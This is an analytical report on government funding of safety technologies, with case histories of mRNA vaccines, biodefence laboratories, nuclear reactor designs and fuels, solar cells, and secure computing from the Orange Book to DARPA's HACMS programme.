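Biodefence agencies also paid for some of the early work on the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. These vaccines carry instructions that cells use to make one protein of the virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise it. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much the American government contributed.

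"US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines" (2023) traces the funding behind four inventions the vaccines needed: the fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells, the chemical changes that stop the body from attacking the mRNA, the structure of the virus's spike protein, and the methods for using mRNA as a vaccine in people. The study identifies 205 researchers from patents and histories, then uses their papers to find 2,676 NIH grants. It classes 34 of these as directly related to the four inventions, and adds contracts from BARDA and the Department of Defense.

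By March 2022 the US government had spent $31.9 billion, in 2022 dollars, on mRNA covid-19 vaccines and the research behind them. Only $337 million of that, about 1 percent, was spent before the pandemic. BARDA gave $148 million to the American company Moderna for a Zika vaccine, the NIH spent $116 million, and DARPA gave $72 million to Moderna and the German company CureVac. Once the pandemic began, the government spent $29.2 billion on vaccine purchases, $2.2 billion on trials and $108 million on manufacturing and laboratory science.

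DARPA funded mRNA vaccines early. The first human trial of an mRNA vaccine, against rabies, began in 2013 after the Department of Defense had funded CureVac. The department also paid for work on vaccines against chikungunya, Zika and HIV. This funding steered research toward a method that researchers can quickly adapt to a new virus, and the agency was paying for experience with that method as much as for any one vaccine.

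A funding trace shows who paid for research but not what would have happened without the money, so it cannot establish Lalani and colleagues' claim that public money was crucial. It also starts from a success, so it misses public money spent on vaccines that nobody uses. The total depends on which funding the researchers count. They found another 603 NIH grants, worth $5.9 billion, that were indirectly related. They did not count foreign money, although the Canadian government paid for much of the work on the fatty particles.

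There are still reasons to think the early money mattered. Zika and chikungunya vaccines promised little profit, so private investors had less reason to fund them. Work on virus proteins that began with a failed vaccine in 1966 led NIH scientists and others to determine the structure of a coronavirus protein in 2016. That let them describe the new coronavirus's spike protein within weeks in 2020. Companies rarely fund research for that long without a product in sight.

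The evidence on individual companies is less favourable. American regulators authorised two mRNA vaccines in December 2020, one from Moderna and one from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, although Lalani and colleagues list no American payment to BioNTech before the pandemic. CureVac had DARPA funding but produced neither vaccine. Three firms are too few to settle the question, but the pattern suggests that the shared science, which all of them could use, mattered more than the grants to particular companies.

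A public programme can be worth its cost even if the vaccine would have arrived only a month later without it. Lalani and colleagues cite an estimate that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 1.1 million American deaths in their first year, or about 92,000 a month. If the $337 million brought the vaccines forward by one month, it cost less than $4,000 for each life saved. If the chance of that was only one in ten, the expected cost was still under $40,000. These are crude averages, and they make the programme look more cost-effective than it was because they leave out the failures. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* puts civilian biodefence spending since 2001 at around $79 billion. If all of that is counted as the cost of gaining the same month, the figure rises to over $800,000 per life, though the rest of the spending also bought other protection.

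The comparison with VaxGen also shows when a purchase promise works. In 2004 the government promised to buy a vaccine that was years from completion, from a firm that bore the risk alone. When it promised to buy vaccines in 2020, researchers had already solved the main scientific problems, the government paid for some of the trials, and the companies were larger and better funded. The 2020 promises, for hundreds of millions of doses, probably sped up the last stage of development, but the same promises in 2004 could not have produced an mRNA vaccine.

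### Whether protection added to the danger

Research on dangerous pathogens puts more people in contact with them. After 2001, NIAID planned two large national high-security laboratories and at least 14 regional ones. The National Academies' *United States High-Containment Biological Labs and Regulations* reports that the government's select-agent programme had registered 1,495 laboratories by 2010, but treats the figure as only a rough guide to the number of high-security laboratories. Morse reports that 13,171 people had approval to work with select agents or enter places that held them at the end of 2012. Mark Wheelis, an expert on biological weapons at the University of California, Davis, accepted a small increase in high-security laboratories, but argued that building them all over the country would do public health more harm than good.

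The anthrax letters of 2001 are the strongest evidence for this worry. The FBI concluded that they were sent by a scientist at the Army's biodefence institute, who died in 2008 before any trial. Morse writes only that the spores "presumably" came from a federal laboratory. If the FBI was right, the attack that prompted the build-up came from inside the kind of programme that Congress then expanded.

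If three times as many people have access to a pathogen, and each is as likely as before to misuse it, the expected number of insider attacks triples. Vaccines and treatments must then cut the harm from each attack by more than two thirds to make people safer from insiders. Good countermeasures might do that. They also protect against natural outbreaks and against attackers who collect a pathogen from the wild, and the number of those attackers does not depend on the number of laboratories. The rules that Casman criticised exist partly to make each person with access less likely to misuse a pathogen.

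The incident record is fairly reassuring about theft. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and releases, but none of theft. Investigators confirmed one loss, which occurred in one of 3,412 shipments, and the FBI concluded that a commercial shipper had destroyed the package. Still, laboratories can report only what they notice, and a true rate of up to three thefts in seven years is statistically compatible with a record of none. Accidents look more common, with 639 reports of releases, or about 90 a year.

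The sharpest dispute concerns experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious in order to understand it. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found broad agreement that such work carries risks of accident and misuse, and that it has taught scientists how pathogens infect people and spread, but not on how far it has led directly to vaccines or treatments. GAO relied on 11 publications, seven of them commentaries, a handful of official and policy reports, and interviews with eight experts, so its findings are more a summary of opinion than a measurement. The NIH suspended funding for such projects in June 2025, after an order from the White House.

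The hazard also varies with the type of spending. Scientists can design an mRNA vaccine from a virus's genetic sequence, and a stockpile of antibiotics requires no new pathogen laboratory. Funders who want protection with little added danger could favour such work. For research that needs live pathogens, the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* describes how strict licensing and limits on new laboratories may improve security but also slow research on countermeasures. Officials would need to know the total risk to choose sensibly. GAO has recommended that one federal body assess the combined risk from all high-containment laboratories, but the government had not acted on the recommendation by December 2025.

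## Energy case histories: solar cells, safer reactors and safer fuel

Tracing mRNA funding meant starting from a successful vaccine and working back to the money. Energy technologies have longer histories, and historians know a good deal about the designs that lost as well as those that won. They have also traced public money as far as the buyer.

### How the Navy's reactor won

All the large nuclear reactors in the United States are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry heat away from the fuel and to slow the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Other designs use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or graphite with a gas as the coolant. Some engineers argue that gas-cooled designs are safer, because graphite absorbs a lot of heat and a gas cannot boil away.

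In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan attributed the dominance of light water reactors to their early lead. The US Navy chose light water for its submarines, which needed a compact reactor, and paid for much of the early development. Light water therefore had a long head start when a civilian market appeared, and it was entrenched by the time other designs were ready. The argument rests on increasing returns. Firms improve a design as they build and run more reactors, so an early lead tends to grow even if the leading design is inferior. This resembles the path dependence in the models of clean energy, except that engineers learn from operating reactors as well as from research.

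If Cowan is right, the Navy unintentionally steered civilian nuclear power for decades, and affected the safety of power stations, when it chose a reactor for its submarines.

*Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history commissioned by the Energy Department, gives a different explanation, that light-water reactors won a contest with other types. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American nuclear research and also regulated the industry, paid for experimental reactors of several types and then for demonstration plants. Light-water reactors proved the cheapest and most reliable. After the alternatives failed in the second round of demonstrations, the commission put most of its effort into light water.

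The contest was uneven, though, because the Navy had already paid for years of engineering on light water, so a rival in its first demonstration was competing with a more mature technology. The commission was also comparing cost and reliability, so even a fair result would not have shown which design was safest. Cowan's argument has a gap too, because nobody can show that the rivals would have done better with the same money. Either side could cite Britain, which built gas-cooled reactors for decades and then chose light water for a new plant in the 1980s.

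Whichever account is right, the commercial market did little to test the designs. In 1963 the manufacturers General Electric and Westinghouse began offering complete plants at a fixed price. They lost heavily on the 14 plants they sold this way, but electricity companies took the low prices as a sign of what reactors would cost and ordered another 222 gigawatts of capacity in the 12 years after the first private order. The companies had ordered 70 gigawatts by the time the first full-scale commercial plants were running, so a large part of the American fleet was on order before anyone knew how well it would work. This wave of orders ended in the mid-1970s.

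A government could have compared the safety of reactor designs fairly cheaply in the 1950s, when there were few reactors to replace. The government itself would have had to pay, because neither the Navy nor the electricity companies were asking for a comparison.

### Why solar cells became cheap

Several governments supported solar power in turn. After the oil crisis of 1973, the United States paid for research and bought panels in batches, with stricter specifications for each new batch. American support shrank in the 1980s. Japan began subsidising panels on household roofs in 1994, and in 2000 a German law guaranteed a high fixed price for 20 years to anyone who fed solar power into the grid. Chinese firms then built very large factories, mostly to supply foreign buyers. A typical factory made one megawatt of panels a year in 1980 and a thousand megawatts a year by 2012.

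Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, tried to establish how much each change had contributed. A module is a finished panel, without its mounting or wiring. Measured in 2015 dollars, its cost fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012. Earlier studies had mostly correlated cost with the number of panels produced. Kavlak and colleagues instead began with what a panel is made of:

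*cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) / (power of the panel × share of panels without faults)*

They then calculated how much each variable had changed the total. Between 1980 and 2001, for example, the efficiency of panels, meaning the share of sunlight's energy they turn into electricity, rose from 8 to 13 percent. Efficiency affects all three costs in the top line, because a panel that produces more power spreads each of them over more watts. These costs averaged about $3.48, $3.91 and $4.94 per watt over the period, or $12.33 in all. Multiplying this by the natural logarithm of 13/8, which is 0.486, gives about $6 per watt, or 24 percent of the $25 fall.

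Kavlak and colleagues repeated this for every variable and sorted the results by cause. They credited research with changes that needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, and "learning by doing" with small improvements from routine manufacturing.

| Change, 1980–2012 | Share of the fall in cost | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient panels | 23% | Research |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 21% | Half research, half larger scale |
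| Cheaper silicon | 16% | Mostly the computer chip industry |
| Less silicon in each panel | 14% | Research |
| Larger wafers | 11% | Research |
| Larger factories | 11% | Larger scale |
| Fewer faulty panels | 7% | Learning by doing |

A rise in other factory costs offset about 4 percent of the fall in cost. Overall, Kavlak and colleagues attribute 59 percent of the fall to public and private research, 22 percent to larger scale and 7 percent to learning by doing.

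To compare research grants with support for buyers, the researchers had to decide how much research was paid for by firms that expected to sell more panels. They assumed half, since private and public spending on clean energy research had been similar. Adding half of the 59 percent for research to the other 22 and 7 percent gives their finding that policies to expand the market caused about 60 percent of the fall in cost. MIT News' *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power* attributes roughly 30 percent to government-funded research.

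The 60 percent depends heavily on that assumption. The market's share would be 29 percent if private research had achieved nothing and 88 percent if firms had done all the useful research. The calculation also assumes that policy caused all the market's growth, although some people would have bought panels without a subsidy, for instance where there was no grid.

The overall figures may understate buyers' contribution, however, because they are shares of the total fall in dollars, and $25 of the $28 fall came before 2001, when research mattered most. The later fall from $4 to $1 matters more to a power company choosing between solar and coal. Larger factories contributed 36 percent of that later fall, three times as much as better efficiency.

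Green (2019), an Australian pioneer of solar cells, makes a more basic objection in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, arguing that the method overlooks a "butterfly effect" of chance meetings between people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. For example, an engineer who had studied in Green's laboratory went home and founded Suntech, one of the first big Chinese manufacturers. The objection is fair as far as prediction goes. A breakdown of costs describes the path that solar power took, and another country that copied the German subsidy for a different technology might not get a manufacturer like Suntech.

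The breakdown does show how research and purchases worked together. Laboratories made the panels good enough to sell with a subsidy, and the subsidised sales paid for factories that made them cheap enough to sell without one in many places. Solar power was also unusually suited to this approach, because it replaces electricity from coal without changing anything for the user.

### Reactors that cool themselves

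A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because its fission products are still decaying. The heat is several percent of full power at first and falls slowly. Most reactors use electric pumps to remove it, with diesel generators as backup. In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the generators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the fuel in three reactors melted.

Engineers had been working on a solution since the 1980s. In the Advanced Light Water Reactor programme, the US Department of Energy shared the cost of new designs with the industry, including the Electric Power Research Institute, which electricity companies fund. The future buyers set out their requirements in a document. One result was Westinghouse's AP600, a 600-megawatt reactor with passive cooling, which relies on gravity, evaporation and the tendency of hot fluids to rise.

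Gangloff, in *Westinghouse AP600 Advanced Nuclear Plant Design*, describes how the reactor is cooled if the power fails. Electric power holds certain valves closed, so they open when it is lost. Water in tanks above the reactor then runs down into it, while hot water from the core rises through a heat exchanger in a large pool and sinks back as it cools. The pool starts to boil after about two hours. Its steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment vessel, the shell around the reactor, and drains back into the pool. Outside the vessel, air flows upward past the steel, and water from a tank on the roof runs down it and evaporates. The roof tank lasts three days, and if nobody refilled it, the pressure inside the vessel would reach 90 percent of the design limit after about two weeks.

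Westinghouse estimated that an AP600 would suffer core damage once in about 6 million years of operation, compared with once in 20,000 years for a typical plant of the time. That is about 300 times better, but the estimate counts ordinary pumps and other equipment as well as the passive safety systems. With the passive systems alone, the estimate was once in 130,000 years, about six times better than the typical plant. These are the manufacturer's calculations, and no accident has tested them. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which replaced the Atomic Energy Commission as regulator in the 1970s, ran its own experiments in Oregon and Japan, and the results supported the computer models. The NRC certified the design in December 1999, after an eight-year review.

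Gangloff wrote that the AP600 could compete with the largest nuclear and coal plants then being planned. No electricity company ordered one, so Westinghouse designed a larger version, the AP1000. According to *Study of Cost Effective Large Advanced Pressurized Water Reactors* (Winters, Corletti and Hayashi, 2003), the AP1000 produces about three quarters more heat than the AP600 in a containment vessel that is taller but has the same diameter. Engineers enlarged the water tanks, vents and heat exchanger to match, and kept the estimated risk of core damage about the same. The Energy Department paid for part of this work too.

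From 2001 the department also ran Nuclear Power 2010, which spent over $725 million helping two new reactor designs, including the AP1000, through licensing and site selection. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) counts it as a partial success. Companies abandoned two AP1000s during construction in South Carolina. Two more, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024, years late and far over budget. China built four. The National Academies blamed poor project management for the American projects' problems and thought further American orders highly unlikely, though a presidential order in 2025 set a goal of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030.

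It is difficult to say how much of this was due to public money. In *Was It Worth It?* (2001), a National Research Council committee faced the same difficulty with the Energy Department's research on energy efficiency and fossil fuels. As a simple rule, it assumed that without the department, industry would have introduced the same technology five years later. The committee also gave some credit for options, meaning technologies that are ready if needed.

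The committee did not study reactors, but applying the rule to them shows one of its limits. The AP600 gets no credit except as an option, because having a reactor design five years sooner has no benefit if nobody builds it. For the AP1000, the rule is probably too strict. The NRC certified the design in 2006, and China ordered its four reactors in 2007. If the design had not been ready until 2011, China would probably have bought another supplier's reactors, which would have stood on the same sites for 60 years. The rule measures how much a programme speeds up a technology, but when buyers choose once in a generation, a five-year delay can also change which design they buy.

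The rule may also be too generous, since Westinghouse and the electricity companies were paying for part of the work and might have paid for more of it, though nobody knows how much more.

The Next Generation Nuclear Plant, a parallel programme, had no committed buyer. It was meant to build a gas-cooled reactor, a type that light-water reactors had shut out of the market, to supply heat to factories as well as generate electricity. The Energy Department dropped its plans to build the reactor in 2011, after eight years and $640 million, largely because it could not agree with industry on how to share the cost.

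Research on TRISO, a fuel for such reactors, did better. Each speck of uranium in the fuel has several coatings, including one of silicon carbide, that hold in radioactive material at high temperatures. The National Academies call it the "crown jewel" of more than $1 billion of spending on advanced fuels since 2003, and several private firms have chosen it for new reactors. In 2023 and 2024, regulators allowed one of them, Kairos Power, to start building test reactors. It is still uncertain whether the fuel will be affordable. If it is, the programme will have preserved an option that the market had closed off in the 1960s.

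### Fuel that tolerates accidents

The passive designs did not make existing reactors safer. The fuel in those reactors consists of uranium oxide pellets inside zirconium alloy tubes, known as cladding, with walls about half a millimetre thick. If the cooling water boils away, the hot zirconium reacts with the steam. The reaction gives off heat, which speeds it up, and hydrogen, which exploded in the reactor buildings at Fukushima.

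After the accident, Congress told the Energy Department to develop fuel that would tolerate such conditions better, and began paying for the work in 2012. The money went to Westinghouse, Framatome and General Electric's fuel business, which supply most American reactor fuel. The two changes that proved most practical were doped pellets and coated cladding. Doped pellets contain a small amount of another material, such as chromium oxide, which helps them hold in radioactive gas and press less hard on the cladding. Coated cladding has a thin outer layer of chromium that separates the zirconium from the steam.

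*Light Water Reactor Fuels R&D to Support Nuclear Power Plant Power Uprates* (Kamerman and Wachs, 2026) puts the useful range of the chromium coating at roughly 800 to 1,300 °C. Within that range, the coating slows the cladding's reaction with steam, so the cladding stays intact longer and produces less hydrogen. Above it, the chromium and zirconium melt together. The coating therefore gives operators more time to restore cooling, but it cannot replace cooling. At Fukushima, where operators struggled for days to restore it, the coating might have delayed the damage but not prevented it.

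Fuel is slow to test because it has to spend years in a working reactor. According to Power Magazine's *Urgency Ramping Up to Commercialize Nuclear Accident Tolerant Fuels by 2025*, the companies had placed test fuel in ten American plants by August 2021. One batch of 20 rods, with different combinations of cladding and pellet, spent about 18 months in the reactor at the Byron plant in Illinois, and a national laboratory then took another year to examine it.

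At that point the Energy Department said it was "still on track" for a commercial introduction by 2025. That was optimistic, because the first complete assembly of the new fuel, with 176 coated rods, had entered the Calvert Cliffs reactor in Maryland only that year. It is due to stay there for three two-year cycles, until spring 2027, with laboratory examination to follow.

Coated cladding missed the target. In June 2026 the NRC was still reviewing the first industry submission on a chromium-coated design, according to its *Development, Qualification, and Licensing of Advanced Nuclear Fuel Concepts* (2026). The U.S. Department of Energy's *Framatome Advanced Fuel Assembly Completes Second Fuel Cycle* (2025) gives the new goal as widespread adoption by 2030. Kamerman and Wachs write that the present coatings suit only pressurised water reactors. They expect a version by the mid-2030s for boiling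 water reactors, the type that melted down at Fukushima and that makes up about a third of the American fleet.

Doped pellets have done much better. The NRC has approved versions from all the major suppliers, and World Nuclear News' *Accident-tolerant fuel completes second US PWR cycle* reports that eight American plants already use Framatome's. The programme deserves only part of the credit. Engineers had worked on accident-tolerant fuel since the early 2000s, and General Electric created one of its coatings outside the programme. Some doped pellets were already in commercial use by 2021, when the rest of the effort was still at the test-rod stage.

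### Safety as a selling point

The programme's definition of accident-tolerant fuel has changed. In 2019 Congress added higher enrichment (a larger share of the uranium that splits easily) and higher burnup (more energy from each rod before it is replaced). A 2024 law widened the definition of advanced fuel again. In 2025 the presidential order on reactors called for 5 gigawatts of extra output from existing plants, and the final phase of the fuel programme, which began in 2026, is devoted to that goal. The NRC now lists higher burnup and enrichment among accident-tolerant fuels, but this is relabelling, because neither makes fuel more tolerant of accidents.

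Its supporters could reply that no one would buy the fuel otherwise, and rough arithmetic supports them. Gangloff estimated the chance of a large release of radioactivity from a typical plant at about 5 in a million per year. If such an accident cost $200 billion, the expected loss would be $1 million a year. A coating that cut the risk by a fifth would be worth $200,000 a year, and most of that benefit would go to the neighbours, because American law limits what the owner must pay. If the same fuel let a 1,000-megawatt reactor produce 5 percent more power, the owner would earn an extra $16 million a year, assuming 8,000 hours of operation and $40 per megawatt-hour. The accident cost and the effect of the coating are guesses, but the gap is so wide that better guesses would hardly change the answer.

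The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, promotes the fuel on economic grounds. It told Power Magazine that longer intervals between refuelling could cut the amount of fuel needed by about 30 percent. Kamerman and Wachs expect mainly economic advantages to drive adoption once the public programme ends.

However, a plant can earn more by using up the safety margin that coated cladding adds. Operators today avoid any condition in which the water film on the cladding could dry out. The industry hopes that regulators will allow brief dry periods at higher temperatures with coated cladding, which would permit more power. The reactor would then run closer to its limits, though the coating would make those limits less dangerous to exceed. Carmakers similarly used gains in engine efficiency to add horsepower.

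More power also means more heat after shutdown. If a reactor produces 20 percent more power, which is possible with further changes to fuel and plant according to industry studies, the same volume of water boils away in five hours instead of six. A coating that adds less than an hour of protection would leave operators with less time than before. Higher burnup brings another hazard, because heavily used pellets can break into fragments and escape if a rod bursts. The NRC convened an expert panel on this in 2024 and has been drafting guidance since.

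Plants would still have to meet the legal safety standard, since the NRC must approve each change, but the programme was originally meant to exceed that standard. The result depends on how much of the new safety margin regulators let owners use to raise output. If owners could use all of it, Congress would have paid for more output rather than more safety. A rule that held back half would give owners a reason to buy the fuel and still leave the public safer. The AP1000 shows that engineers can raise output without raising the estimated risk if they also enlarge the safety systems.

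On the evidence so far, pursuing extra output seems a reasonable compromise to get coated cladding into reactors at all. It is harder to defend describing higher burnup and enrichment as safety improvements. A funder reviewing the programme in 2030 should assess the number of coated rods in use and the remaining safety margin separately from the added generating capacity.

### Who the buyer was

The technologies in these histories differ most in who was supposed to buy them.

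| Technology | Intended buyer | What the buyer wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water reactor | US Navy, then electricity companies | A compact engine, later cheap power | Took over the American market |
| Solar panels | Households and power producers with subsidies | A secure return on the panel | Cost fell by 96 percent from 1980 to 2012 |
| AP600 | Electricity companies | Cheaper power than gas or coal | None built |
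| AP1000 | Electricity companies in the US and China | A large, licensed plant | Six built, two abandoned |
| Next Generation Nuclear Plant | Factories and electricity companies, none committed | Heat and power at low risk to themselves | Cancelled before construction |
| Doped pellets | Owners of existing reactors | Better everyday performance | In regular use |
| Coated cladding | Owners of existing reactors | More power from the same plant | Still in tests |

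In every case where a technology spread, its buyers wanted it for some reason other than safety. The Navy's purchases changed civilian reactors more than any safety programme did. Seven selected cases cannot prove a rule, but they fit the economic models, which predict that a safety feature added to an existing product will need support for as long as its benefits go to others.

Solar power is the best argument for demand pull, but the reactor boom of the 1960s had plenty of demand and went badly. Gillespie and colleagues found that building costs and construction times kept rising throughout, a "reverse learning curve". New safety rules and larger, more complicated designs were part of the reason. About half of the companies that bought reactors bought only one, so they had little chance to learn from experience. Solar firms made millions of identical panels and could see within months whether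 a change had worked. A promise to buy is therefore likely to work better for small products made in large numbers than for large ones built rarely. Fuel assemblies are closer to the first kind, since owners replace them every few years.

That suggests another way to get coated cladding adopted. A regulator can create demand with a rule, as the NRC did after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, when it imposed new requirements on both finished plants and those under construction. But it would struggle to justify such a rule for a benefit of $200,000 a year, so a subsidy might be easier. Uranium and its enrichment make up nearly 80 percent of the cost of a fuel assembly, so even if the coating raised all the other costs by a quarter, the assembly would cost only about 5 percent more. The government could pay that difference on every coated assembly, much as Germany paid extra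 for solar power, and plant owners would not need more output to make the purchase worthwhile.

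## Secure computing case histories: the Orange Book and DARPA's HACMS

Owners of nuclear plants had little reason to buy safer fuel unless it also earned them money. Computers ought to be easier for a government to steer. The US military was the world's most important customer for them from the 1940s onward, according to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), so it could in principle insist on safe ones. It tried to do so in the 1980s with a rating scheme known as the Orange Book. Thirty years later, DARPA tried again with its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which paid engineers to rebuild the software of real vehicles.

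### The security kernel

The problem began in the 1960s with time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once from separate terminals. Until then, the armed services had processed classified information on machines in locked vaults. Then the Air Force wanted a single computer to hold secrets and also serve people without security clearance. According to Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, a Pentagon committee had concluded by 1970 that existing technology could not do this safely. Whenever "tiger teams" of friendly attackers tested a system, they got in, even after its owners had spent millions of dollars on repairs.

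In 1972 an Air Force panel proposed an $8 million research programme based on Major Roger Schell's idea of a security kernel. An operating system is too large for anyone to check completely, so Schell wanted to move every decision about who may read or change data into one small program at its centre. This kernel would check every request, protect itself from tampering and be simple enough to analyse in full. If it worked, a fault elsewhere in the operating system could not leak secrets. An early demonstration kernel had about 1,000 instructions.

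Engineers also needed an exact definition of what the kernel should enforce. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, supplied the standard one. Under their "no read up" rule, a user with secret clearance cannot open a top-secret file. Under "no write down", a program that has opened a secret file cannot write to an unclassified one. The second rule stops a Trojan horse, a program that does a useful job while quietly copying secrets to a place where a spy can read them.

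Real systems needed exceptions to the rules. The program that sent documents to the printers handled files at every level, so it had to break the rule against writing data to a lower level. Engineers therefore had to show by other means that it was trustworthy. Programs could also signal to each other in ways the rules did not cover. For instance, one could keep the processor busy while another timed the delay.

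### Ratings instead of contracts

The Air Force began designing a full system around a security kernel, but the project collapsed in 1976, largely because some senior officials believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving. DARPA kept the research going with at least four projects to build secure operating systems.

Then Steve Walker, who had run DARPA's computer security research before moving to the Pentagon, changed the approach. The government would publish criteria and rate commercial products against them, and manufacturers would improve their products to win military orders. The Pentagon set up an evaluation centre inside the National Security Agency in 1981 and published the criteria in an orange cover in August 1983.

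| Rating | What the product needed, in addition to the ratings above it in this table | Ratings awarded, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can control who opens their files | 1 |
| C2 | Records of who did what, and no leftover data in reused storage | 32 |
| B1 | Classification labels on data, which the system enforces | 28 |
| B2 | A clearly defined formal model of security | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design fits the model | 5 |
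| A1 | A mathematical proof that the design fits the model | 4 |

These counts come from Lipner's history and include repeat ratings of new versions. Officials expected manufacturers to earn a C2 rating quickly, move on to B1, which they nicknamed "training wheels", and then do the real work at B2 and above. By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems, Honeywell's Multics and SCOMP, had reached B2 or higher.

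### Slow ratings and missing buyers

The rating process caused part of the trouble. The Orange Book was written by people who had worked together for years and understood one another's terms, but other people applied it. Evaluators and manufacturers argued over whether the rules for "named objects" covered messages between programs, and one evaluator defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also demanded more design documents for the lower ratings than manufacturers expected, so companies hired people to write documents that were useful to the evaluators but not to the companies' own engineers.

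Blacker, a set of devices for protecting a defence network, received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation and seven years after development began. If rival machines doubled in speed every two years, the newest would be nearly six times as fast as a product that had gone unchanged for five years by the time it went on sale.

Digital Equipment Corporation conceived a security kernel for its VAX computers in 1981 and had a prototype by 1984, but outside testing did not begin until late 1989. By then the intended hardware was slow and expensive by the standards of the time. The kernel also didn't support Ethernet, and it was designed for time-sharing when customers were moving to desktop workstations. Digital cancelled it in 1990. Lipner, the manager who made that decision, later wrote the history of the Orange Book.

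MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Proofs and evaluation made secure products late and expensive, so buyers chose newer and cheaper ones, and the low sales kept the cost per copy high. If security work adds $15 million to a product's cost, it adds $500,000 per copy when 30 are sold but only $5,000 when 3,000 are. SCOMP sold fewer than 30 copies. When Honeywell's marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent compared with a B3, the company gave up further proofs. American export controls also reduced sales abroad.

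Military buyers were part of the problem. Their requests for proposals implied strong security, but they often waived or weakened the requirement. They had some reason to, because the Naval Research Laboratory found a message system built on the Bell–LaPadula rules almost unusable. Civilian buyers wanted the rules even less, because they didn't classify files as secret or top secret, and banks worried more about someone altering their records than reading them.

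Purchasing did work when the government asked for a lower level of security. A 1987 policy with the slogan "C2 by '92" required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Most manufacturers put their standard operating systems through the evaluation, so buyers could hardly avoid a rated product. Of the 76 ratings between 1984 and 1998, 52 came in 1992 or later. An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book after 1999, and the Pentagon formally cancelled the book in 2002.

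### What the scheme left behind

Nearly every operating system now has the basic features that C2 required, though Lipner considers it an open question whether manufacturers would have added them anyway. But when independent researchers began demonstrating flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, officially rated products did no better under attack than others. In 2014 the scheme's American successor stopped broad evaluations of operating systems because the security benefit did not justify the cost.

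Lipner thinks the scheme did more harm than good, partly because it drew researchers into dead ends, such as ever more elaborate models of the rules on secret files. It therefore displaced other safety research, which counting the ratings would not reveal. Lipner had a manufacturer's grievances, but MacKenzie and Pottinger, who interviewed many of the people involved, describe much the same failure. They also show that funding for computer security research had a lasting benefit, because it paid for several of the early tools for checking proofs by machine.

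### Proving the program itself

Even an A1 rating required proof only of a product's design. Early drafts included a higher class, A2, that required proof of the code itself, but officials dropped it because such proofs were beyond the tools of the time. In 1985 Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, specialists in automated proof, complained that the government was funding a "travesty of mathematical proof", in which one team wrote the code while another proved things about a separate specification.

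Formal verification of code means proving, with a computer checking each step, that a program always does what its specification requires. Testing cannot establish this for most programs because they have too many possible inputs. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion, and testing a billion of them every second would take 585 years. A proof covers all of them at once, just as a proof about triangles covers every triangle.

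The guarantee depends on the specification and on the assumptions behind the proof. CompCert, a French program that translates code in the language C into processor instructions, came with a proof that the translation was correct. When researchers tested it and similar programs without such proofs on randomly generated code, they found errors in CompCert only in parts that the proof did not cover or that it assumed to be correct. The other programs also had errors in the part that CompCert's proof covered.

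seL4, a small kernel written in Australia between 2004 and 2009, was the first general-purpose operating system kernel with a proof of its code, according to Heiser, Klein and Andronick (2020), in *seL4 in Australia*. It divides a computer into compartments and controls all communication between them, so a fault or an intruder in one compartment cannot reach the others. Later proofs covered the translation into machine instructions and the separation between compartments. They don't cover information that leaks through timing, the problem that had troubled designers in the 1970s.

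Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that the kernel has about 10,000 lines of code and its proof about 480,000. They put the work at two person-years to write the kernel, 11 more to prove it, and nine on better proof tools. At 220 working days a year, that is about four lines of verified code a day, even without counting the tools. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote an estimate that trained specialists in the early 1980s managed two to six lines a day. The researchers had learned to verify a fast, practical kernel, but they had not greatly reduced the work that verification takes.

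### Attacks on a quadcopter and a helicopter

HACMS began in 2012 and ran for about four and a half years. Its air team worked on a hobbyist's quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. DARPA hired a red team of professional attackers to test the vehicles before the work began and after each phase.

| Test | What the attackers had | Result |
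|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft, original software | Six weeks, with all documents and source code | They could take control of either aircraft |
| Quadcopter, after phase 1 | The same | They found no way in |
| Both aircraft, after phase 2 | The same, plus full control of the compartment that ran the camera | They could disrupt the camera but could not leave its compartment |
| Helicopter in flight, 2017 | Malicious camera software and an infected maintenance drive | They compromised some subsystems, but the aircraft flew its course safely |

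Before HACMS, attackers needed less than an hour to compromise the Little Bird helicopter, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues. In the 2017 flight, a safety pilot was on board but never had to touch the controls, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018). In August 2021, DARPA took the HACMS quadcopter to the DEF CON hacker conference and invited anyone to attack it. Gernot Heiser, who led the seL4 group, says it withstood the attacks.

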